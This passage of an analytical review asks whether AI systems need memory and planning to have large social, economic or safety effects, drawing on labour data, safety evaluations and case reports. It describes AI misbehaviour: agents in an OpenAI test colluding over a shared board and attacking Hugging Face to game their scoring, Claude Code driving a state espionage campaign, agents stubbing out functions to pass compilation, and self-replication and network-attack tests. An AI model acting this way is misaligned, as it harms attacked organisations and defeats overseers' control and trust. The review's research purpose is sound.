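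| Agents (from January 2026) | Notes, files and summaries of earlier work | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 245 | About 8% fewer workers under 30 |

The freelance results are the best counterexample in these data to the idea that a model, or the software around it, needs persistent memory or good planning to have a large effect. If a 21% fall in demand counts as large, systems with neither had a large effect. But the clients could have supplied the missing memory and planning, because a freelance post describes a task already separated from other work, and the client remembers what the task is for.

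Demand for freelancers fell in 2023 probably because clients stopped advertising small jobs that they could now do themselves with a chatbot's help. They were not handing entire projects to AI, since even in October 2025 the best agent completed only 2.5% of the whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

In the payroll data, the divergence also starts in early 2023, but that date is less certain because exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground by 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the relative position of young workers in the most exposed jobs has fallen about 30 percentage points since its peak in mid-2020. Of those, 13 points only reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 came after November 2022. By their headline measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, two months after the first agents became widely available and well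 before most workplaces used them. It then grew to 19%. The main cause of the gap therefore did not require agents that could plan and carry out long tasks.

Dominski and colleagues found stronger signs of a late acceleration. They estimate that the three-year decline in workers under 30 was about 3% for the window ending in the last quarter of 2025 and 8% for the window ending one quarter later, when the agent stage begins. If agents caused the change, it was suspiciously fast, because firms would have had to cut hiring in the same quarter that agents came into wide use. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 2.7 points, and the 2025 figure excludes October because of the government shutdown. The researchers accept that two quarters of data cannot separate the effect of agents from that of anything else that changed in early 2026.

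The pattern across occupations also cannot show which abilities mattered, because the occupations that became more exposed with reasoning models are almost the same ones that became more exposed with agents. The two measures have a correlation of 0.98. The dates suggest that a modest effect began early and may have grown as the tools improved. They give little support to the idea that there was no effect until the tools reached a minimum level of ability.

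### Do smoother systems replace more workers?

If models have been getting smoother, the growing gap for young workers fits the hypothesis by Morris and colleagues that smoother systems tend to replace labour. But the gap could also have grown simply because models became better or cheaper. In the two-task example from Morris and colleagues, the newer Gemini model was smoother, but its average score also rose, from 0.49 to 1.38 standard deviations above the human average.

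Usage data pose a problem for the hypothesis. In the September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface followed automation patterns, in which the user hands over the task, compared with about 50% of use in the chat application. Anthropic offers its models through both routes, so the difference probably depends more on the tasks and on how firms connect the model to their work than on the model's profile.

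AI use is also associated with employment losses for some workers and gains for others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of automating use in their occupation. For people aged 41 to 49, it rose by 2.4% for each additional standard deviation of complementary use. Dominski and colleagues found that in more exposed occupations the number of workers under 30 without a degree fell, while the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose. The models' uneven abilities across tasks can't alone explain these differences, because both groups work with the same models.

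A better version of the hypothesis would compare what the model lacks with what a particular worker contributes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, and complements tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Their evidence for the second claim is stronger, because the link between tacit knowledge and faster job growth for experienced workers remains significant when they control for education, while the link between codified knowledge and slow growth in entry-level jobs does not.

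Memory may matter here in a different way than Morris and colleagues proposed. Workers build up tacit knowledge over years, and Hendrycks and colleagues scored 2025 models near zero for storing new experience. Poor memory might therefore affect which workers AI replaces, while still allowing it to replace some. But experienced workers also have authority, contacts and legal responsibility, and firms find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone.

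The size of an occupation's rise in exposure is also a poor guide to its share of the estimated effect. Computer occupations saw the largest rise, yet Dominski and colleagues attribute only 2% of their estimate for workers under 30 to them. Office and administrative jobs account for 42%, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. One possible reason is that many customer enquiries are short and the company already stores the customer's history, so a system can answer them with little memory of its own. More of a programmer's job depends on knowing the project.

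### Why slow adoption could explain the same data

If an insurer tries an AI claims assistant but never expands it beyond a pilot, a survey would not show why. The assistant may forget how the firm handles unusual cases, or its answers may cost too much to check. Staff may not trust it, a regulator may require a person to sign each decision, or the insurer may not have redesigned the process around the tool. Comparing years doesn't isolate the cause either, because new products changed in memory, planning, reliability and price at the same time.

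Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that such frictions largely determine how fast AI affects the economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, getting users to adopt them, and making the slower changes in organisations and law that let a technology spread. In work where errors are dangerous, the pace depends on how quickly a firm can show that a tool is safe. In other work, it depends on how quickly firms reorganise. For example, electric motors did little for factories for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around them.

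Usage data measure both how many people use AI and how much they use it. In one 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, flat profits are not evidence that AI systems have too little memory or planning ability to affect work, and a model with an excellent memory would not transform most firms quickly. The McKinsey results fit their argument. So do the freelance results, since a client can stop posting small jobs without reorganising anything. The growth of coding agents is harder to explain this way, because twenty hours a week is heavy use for a tool that came out in 2025. However, software releases have risen much less, which suggests that the rest of the development process is changing more slowly.

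Slow adoption and poor memory also overlap. The missing context that Anthropic's index describes is partly an organisational problem, because firms have not gathered their records, and partly a memory problem, because a new employee would pick up much of the same information on the job. The AI Patel has in mind, which learns this way, might therefore require less reorganisation by firms, but it would still face regulation, questions of legal responsibility and limited demand for its output.

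A staggered release of memory features could help separate these causes. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all its Plus subscribers in April 2024, it left out Europe and South Korea. Researchers with access to usage records could compare how people's work with the same models changed in the included and excluded countries. A large employer could run a more controlled test by giving persistent memory to randomly chosen teams and recording how much work each team delegates to the AI, how long the work takes and whether the team hires fewer people.

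## Safety tests with and without a person directing the AI

Employment figures don't show how much of the memory and planning comes from an AI system and how much from the people using it. Safety tests give a better indication, because researchers decide in advance how much of a dangerous task the AI must do itself. In some tests, a person keeps track of the goal, the plan and what has happened, while the AI supplies knowledge or skill. In others, the AI receives a goal and has to do the rest. The results suggest that an AI needs little memory or planning of its own to be effective at a short task that a person has set up. It needs much more to carry out a long task itself, although software can supply part of it.

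### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

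The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, about 17% of novices would finish with AI, compared with 6.6% without it.

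Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Participants with AI still got further before failing. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

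The participants had to supply most of the memory and planning. The organisers gave them objectives but no protocols, so they had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, decide which tasks to run in parallel, and keep track of experiments that lasted for days. The AI could suggest steps, but the participants had to adapt them to what was on the bench.

The recorded failures do not look like memory failures. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents in a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner than those without it, and chose the right ones about as often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests they lacked hands-on knowledge that is easier to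 show than to describe.

Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, so this spike in ability had little measurable effect, as Morris and colleagues would expect. But the missing factors seem to have been accurate detail and manual skill. The trial did not vary the AI's memory or planning, and a small effect could not refute the claim that a large effect requires those skills.

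Developers have been more worried than these results alone would justify. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, several companies announced in 2025 that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a danger threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Their announcements are compatible with the trial, because failing to rule out a risk is a much weaker finding than measuring one. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might catch the errors that misled a novice. None of this evidence shows that memory is the skill that would turn a modest benefit into a large one.

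### Persuasion in conversations of a few minutes

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team came from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI models) and other institutions. They ran four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader.

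In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them 8.3 points after an average of eight hours' paid preparation. They reached 9.7 points after practising against the AI that had beaten them, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

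These tasks required almost no memory beyond the conversation. The median political chat had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes, which fits easily into a context window. Hackenburg and colleagues also did most of the planning. They recruited the audience, set the positions to argue for, and instructed the models to provide a lot of information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The AI still needed some ability to plan a conversation, because it had to choose its facts and answer objections, but it did not have to decide whom to approach or when to try again.

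The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

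Accuracy mattered much less. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt that the persuader had lied. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that is unusually good at persuasion and unusually poor at factual accuracy. On this evidence, its inaccuracy would do little to limit its influence and would make that influence more harmful.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A single conversation could therefore matter a great deal on the day of a vote or an appeal but very little a year later.

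Persistent memory might matter more for lasting influence. An AI that talked to the same person every week could return to last week's objection, and a persuader the person trusts may have an advantage over a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Even if that required memory, a campaign could store the transcripts and load them into each new chat.

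### A simulated network attack with 32 steps

To break into a computer network without help, an AI has to keep a long task going. AISI built a simulated company network to test this, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* contrasts this test with exercises that cover one skill at a time. No model could do the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. But a real attack strings together dozens of such steps across many machines.

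The table combines those results with later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

| Model | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

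The later version of Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In the first simulation, the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance, with only ten attempts each. A small improvement could also produce it. If every step were equally reliable and any failure ended the attempt, finishing three times in ten would require each step to succeed about 96.3% of the time, and finishing six times in ten would require 98.4%. The completion rate can therefore double without the model crossing any minimum level of planning.

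The testers had told the models to attack and given them access to the network, but the models had to work out the rest of the attack themselves. AISI says its simulations require "sustained planning and execution capability", which reasonably describes the task but doesn't explain why some models fail. Mythos Preview may have gone further than Opus 4.6 because it planned better, kept track of more, or was better at the individual steps.

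*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the original evaluation of this simulation ran each model in a standard loop with security tools and a limit of 100 million tokens. Software supplied some of the memory by compressing the history so that long attempts could continue. If AISI used the same setup for Mythos Preview, the model did not need persistent memory of its own to complete 20 hours of expert work, only the ability to use compressed notes well.

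The models also got further when they could use more tokens, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have kept improving beyond the limit of 100 million tokens. A model that plans inefficiently can partly compensate by making more attempts, provided that someone pays for them and failures carry no penalty.

These simulations had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has access, but that the test cannot show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. An attacker would probably need more memory and planning against real defenders, because it would have to change its approach when they responded and remember which of its actions they had noticed.

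Two changes to the experiment would show how much planning and memory matter. To test planning, AISI could give Opus 4.6 the list of steps from a successful attempt and see whether it finishes. If it still stopped halfway, something other than poor planning would be holding it back. To test memory, AISI could run Mythos Preview without the compressed history.

### Component skills for self-replication

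An AI that could copy itself to new computers and keep the copies running would be hard to shut down. AISI's set of tests for this, RepliBench, divides the task into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights, setting up the copy on new machines, and keeping it running for a long time. AISI interprets the results to mean that a model that cannot do these tasks probably cannot replicate, though one that can do all of them might still fail to replicate.

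Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates in AISI's tests of the components of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI said the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. It thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The results are from the third quarter of 2025, before Mythos Preview.

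A 60% score on separate parts is also a poor measure of performance on the complete task. If each of the four stages independently succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed in about 13% of attempts.

The remaining weaknesses only partly concern memory and planning. According to Transformer, models struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. Keeping access for months plausibly requires prospective memory, since the system must notice when a payment is due or a provider has changed its terms. But a model can fail to gain access simply because cloud providers check their customers' identity. Better memory would not give it identity documents, whereas a human accomplice could pass the check in minutes.

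The gains are also hard to attribute to any one ability. In AISI's tests of "autonomy skills" over roughly the same period, the share of hour-long software tasks that models could complete rose from under 5% to more than 40%. Improvements in coding, planning and recovery from mistakes would all have raised both scores.

### What loss of control would require

The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It lists seven abilities that might contribute:

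- acting as an agent, which includes making plans, using tools and pursuing long-term goals despite obstacles
- deception
- inferring what people believe and want
- knowing about its own situation, such as whether it is being tested
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- replicating and adapting itself

The list therefore explicitly includes planning but not memory, although the report cites agents losing track of their progress as one reason to think that long independent operation was not yet feasible. Experts do not agree on which combination of these abilities, or what level of each, would be enough. The AI system must also tend to use these abilities against people's intentions and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity.

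The judgement about long operation dates from early 2026, before AISI tested Mythos Preview and that summer's incidents with AI agents. A model that can do 20 hours of expert work in an undefended network is clearly more capable than the agents the report describes, but it is still far from being able to operate for months while people try to stop it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It grades the evidence for eight properties that theorists connect with loss of control, and rates it "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control. Autonomous replication received a lower rating, "speculative", because the only two studies of it had conflicting results.

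None of the 19 studies did well at showing that its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that better studies can fully solve this, because the most realistic test of a dangerous ability may be too dangerous to run. So a lack of evidence that AI can escape control is weak evidence that it lacks the skills to do so.

Memory is not one of their eight properties either, and planning is covered only under "agency", which includes autonomy, the complexity of goals and generality. They also assessed each property separately and did not model how the properties combine, which is what matters for the claim about a minimum. A system with a poor memory but great skill at persuasion might get people to keep its records and restart it. Its own memory could then be well below what a system working alone would need.

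### Autonomy in developers' safety frameworks

Many AI companies publish frameworks listing the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The International AI Safety Report compares 12 of these frameworks as they stood when it was compiled. All 12 cover some form of misuse by people, such as getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. The table shows which of them also have a category for AI that acts or does AI research on its own.

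| Developer | Category concerning AI that acts by itself |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Autonomous AI research and development |
| Google | Machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Amazon | Automated AI research and development |
| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Magic | Automated AI research; autonomous replication and adaptation |
| G42 | Autonomous operation |
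| xAI, Naver | Loss of control |
| Meta, Nvidia, Cohere | None |

None of the 12 has a separate category for memory, planning or the length of task a model can complete. Nine treat independence as a danger in its own right, most often as AI that automates AI research. The ability to complete long tasks presumably matters within those categories, since research involves long tasks, but the categories concern what the system could cause. A developer can reach the same threshold with a better model or a better scaffold.

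The misuse categories work differently. A model can reach OpenAI's "High" level, for example, if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which it could do by giving expert knowledge to someone who already has a plan. The companies evidently do not assume that a model with poor memory or planning is safe when a person directs it. Their thresholds are precautions rather than measurements, so this counts only as expert opinion against the broadest version of the claim by Morris and colleagues.

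Morris and colleagues argue that the frameworks focus too much on detecting spikes. They want developers to track the floor as well, because they expect a rising floor to make new dangerous spikes more likely and to help a system combine the skills a complex attack requires. If they are right, a company that saw memory and planning improve together would have some warning before its tests detected dangerous weapons or hacking abilities. They offer no data on whether the floor has risen before spikes in the past, although developers could check this in their older models' scores.

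### Are uneven systems safer?

Morris and colleagues argue that systems with very uneven abilities may be safer, because people have to do what the systems can't, but may also cause more accidents, because the systems lack common sense. They call this danger the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend.

The argument that uneven abilities make AI safer assumes that whoever fills the gaps also acts as a check. The tests suggest that this depends on how much the person has to contribute. Novices in the laboratory had to do skilled work for eight weeks, and most of them failed, so the AI's need for human help was a barrier. In the persuasion experiments, people chose the strategy once and the AI then applied it in thousands of conversations. In the network simulation, testers supplied a goal and a way in. An attacker could do the same, which would remove an obstacle for the AI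 without adding any oversight. An AI's dependence on people protects others only when few people can provide the help it needs, or when those who provide it are trying to prevent harm.

None of these safety tests measured accidents, so they provide no direct evidence for the Golem Problem. The breakdown in *Vending-Bench* is a better example, because the agent acted confidently on a false belief about its deliveries, which could have lost a real company money and customers. But few owners would leave an agent in charge if it failed so visibly. Accidents may therefore be most common with moderately capable agents, which are good enough for people to trust with real work but too weak to recognise unusual cases.

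Both arguments could be right about different harms. Better memory and planning would help an agent avoid accidents but also make it better able to resist control. If so, no level of these skills is safest for every purpose.

The harm an agent's gaps can do also depends on where people use it. The International AI Safety Report names three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A forgetful agent that drafts database changes for an engineer to approve will mostly waste the engineer's time. The same agent could delete a year of customer records if it had permission to make the changes itself and lost track of which copy was the backup.

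## Case reports: narrow systems, large projects and incidents

A single system that has a large effect with little memory or planning would refute the strict version of the claim by Morris and colleagues. The clearest examples are tools built for one job. In the best-documented projects and attacks that used general-purpose models, something outside the model kept the records, and people usually set the overall plan.

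### Narrow tools with wide effects

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predictions for over 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

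AlphaFold keeps nothing from one prediction to the next. It looks up related proteins in a database, which resembles semantic memory, but the claim cannot sensibly be about that kind of memory. AlphaFold also doesn't plan. A biologist decides which protein to study, remembers why it matters and designs the experiments that follow.

AlphaFold refutes the claim if the claim covers all AI and if changing how a whole science works counts as a large effect. Such a change may not count, because Morris and colleagues wrote about society, safety and the replacement of labour. AlphaFold's effect on medicine is harder to measure, since drugs take years to develop and their designers need to know more than a protein's shape.

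Recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube and Netflix, affect far more people. A YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations led to over 70% of viewing time, and Netflix staff estimated in 2015 that theirs influenced about 80% of hours watched. Their effect on political opinions is less certain. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

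Recommendation algorithms are a weaker counterexample than AlphaFold, which has neither persistent memory nor planning. They need little planning, since most rank the available items by the user's likely response, although some companies train them to keep users over longer periods. But they rely on a stored record of what each person watched, skipped or liked, which is a form of persistent memory. They therefore contradict only the claim that an AI system needs both memory and planning to affect society, whereas AlphaFold also contradicts the claim that it needs at least one of them.

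These tools matter less if the claim covers only general-purpose models. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises Morris and colleagues' distinction between narrow systems and general ones, which can also do things such as learn new skills. Their 2023 paper listed AlphaFold as a "Superhuman" narrow system. A minimum level across most tasks means little for a tool that does only one, and the 2026 paper's worked example is a general-purpose model, so Morris and colleagues probably meant the claim to cover only general-purpose models.

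Even on that reading, AlphaFold shows how a general-purpose model could have a large effect without much memory or planning. If a chatbot predicted protein shapes equally well, biologists could use it in the same way. But AlphaFold's developers chose a problem that didn't require memory or planning, and firms often want general-purpose models for work that requires both.

### 722 manuscripts in mathematics

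Morris and colleagues used mathematical reasoning as their example of a strength that is not enough to have impact. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists many more, including a claimed proof that five colours are not enough to colour a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour.

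A three-hour problem requires working memory and some planning, but no memory of the previous week. It is less clear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If the model posed those questions, it did part of the planning that mathematicians usually do themselves.

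Some manuscripts use results from other manuscripts, so people, software or the model must have carried those results over. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, because OpenAI did not publish its prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Checks have confirmed only part of the work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

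About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

A Lean check establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean code matches the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* gives an example from September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the model may have produced two different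 proofs.

AI-written mathematics, like AI-written software, has grown faster than people's ability to review it, and human review is now the bottleneck. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

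A model can change how researchers behave before anyone has accepted its proofs, and the effects within mathematics are already large. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own result when they heard rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who is concerned that researchers now have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour can lead others to solve the problem first with AI.

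Effects beyond mathematics are still mostly forecasts. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that such models could accelerate discoveries in medicine and engineering, but gives no examples of this happening. In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* points out that this result, even if correct, does not automatically provide faster methods for practical problems. Someone would still have to find those methods and build them into software.

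The lack of documented effects outside the field fits Morris and colleagues' explanation but is weak evidence for it, because new mathematics usually takes years to find a use, whether a person or an AI system proves it. Outsiders also cannot test whether the model's memory and planning are below any proposed minimum, because the model is unreleased.

### Moving half a million lines of code in 11 days

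Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer and about 50 Claude Code workflows running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

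Sumner made the main decisions. He chose to convert everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude saved the conclusions as a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program had to keep each piece of data and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

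Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. The average file had about 370 lines, so this year-long project became a long series of short tasks. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, places where the code broke the rules of the language. The workflow saved these errors to a file and divided them among the agents. Later workflows handled failed tests the same way, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full test run.

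An agent could therefore start with an empty context window and find out what to do. It could read the rules in the guide and the table, the remaining work in the error lists, and the finished work in about 6,500 saved changes. The old code showed what the new code had to do, and a test suite with over a million checks tested whether the new code worked as required.

Sumner also deliberately limited some agents' information. The reviewers saw only the code changes, without the reasoning behind them, so that they would be less inclined to accept the changes. A shared memory of the whole project might have made them worse at finding mistakes.

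When the process failed, Sumner changed it. Some agents ran commands that interfered with other agents' unfinished work, so he had those commands banned. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty ones, so he had the reviewers reject workarounds that needed a long justification. The research agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues mostly failed to make these kinds of revision for themselves.

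The port introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed, and one of them looks like a failure of prospective memory. The new code used a temporary value for a storage limit, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the right one, but the temporary value stayed in place. This reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. The comment was a written reminder, but nothing in the process made an agent act on it.

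The new version passed every test on all six platforms. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster on his benchmarks. Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy.

The port is good evidence that a model doesn't need persistent memory of its own to do a very large piece of work. It is weaker evidence about planning, because Sumner did so much of the planning and Fable 5 may plan well anyway. Few projects start with a complete working original and a million checks, as the port did. The port replaced no workers directly, since Sumner says the team would never have attempted it by hand.

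### An espionage campaign with human targets

Attackers can divide their work in much the same way. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

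People chose the targets and approved each move to a new stage, and Claude chose many of the steps within each stage. The attackers' software tracked each operation's progress, and Claude wrote notes on what it had found, so the work could continue in a later session or pass to another person.

The 80% to 90% figure is a poor guide to who did the planning. Choosing whom to spy on takes little time compared with thousands of automated actions, but it determines the purpose of all of them. The campaign shows that an AI can do most of the work in a harmful project while people control its aims, but it is not evidence of what Claude would have done without those people.

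Claude's unreliability was also a problem for the attackers. According to Anthropic, it sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Better memory would not necessarily have prevented either mistake.

### Agents that shared a message board

No person chose the target of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test that required them to exploit flaws in practice software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

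Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had set the original task, but the agents chose the attack as a way to get a passing score.

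The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. If the software reset an agent, its memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. An agent near the end of its run could leave results for others, and new agents could read them and join in. The board worked as persistent memory, which nobody at OpenAI had intended to provide.

Much of the planning also happened there. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those made while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed signals for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but these did not always prevent conflicts. In the Bun port, Sumner had dealt with similar conflicts by changing the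 agents' instructions.

Within hours the agents had found a way to produce passing answers, but their plan was partly based on a mistaken assumption that the scoring would also examine how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack. The shared board helped hundreds of agents act on the same mistake, whereas a false belief about deliveries in *Vending-Bench* had ruined only one simulated business.

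Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including the runs of all the central coordinators the investigators identified. The messages were still available, which suggests that stored records were not enough to keep the attack going without agents to direct it. But the agents had also failed to find the information they were looking for, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day, so the loss of the coordinators may not have been the main reason for the decline.

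This case supports the idea that AI needs memory and planning to cause harm over several days without human direction. It also shows that testing one agent at a time could underestimate both. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the group's results alone. A developer would need to know what its agents can store and whom they can reach, as well as how much each can remember.

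### What individual cases can establish

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Who chose the goal | Who planned the work | What lasted between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Biologists | Biologists | Nothing in the system |
| Recommendation algorithms | Companies | Companies | Records of each user's behaviour |
| Mathematical manuscripts | OpenAI, or possibly the model | The model, within each problem | Finished results |
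| Bun port | Sumner | Sumner, with Claude's help | Guides, error lists and saved code |
| Espionage campaign | The attackers | The attackers and Claude | Notes and the attackers' software |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI set the test; agents chose the attack | The agents | Messages and files on a shared board |

A single case such as AlphaFold can refute the strict claim that an AI system needs memory and planning to have large effects. It can't settle the hedged version, which is about how often systems without memory and planning have such effects.

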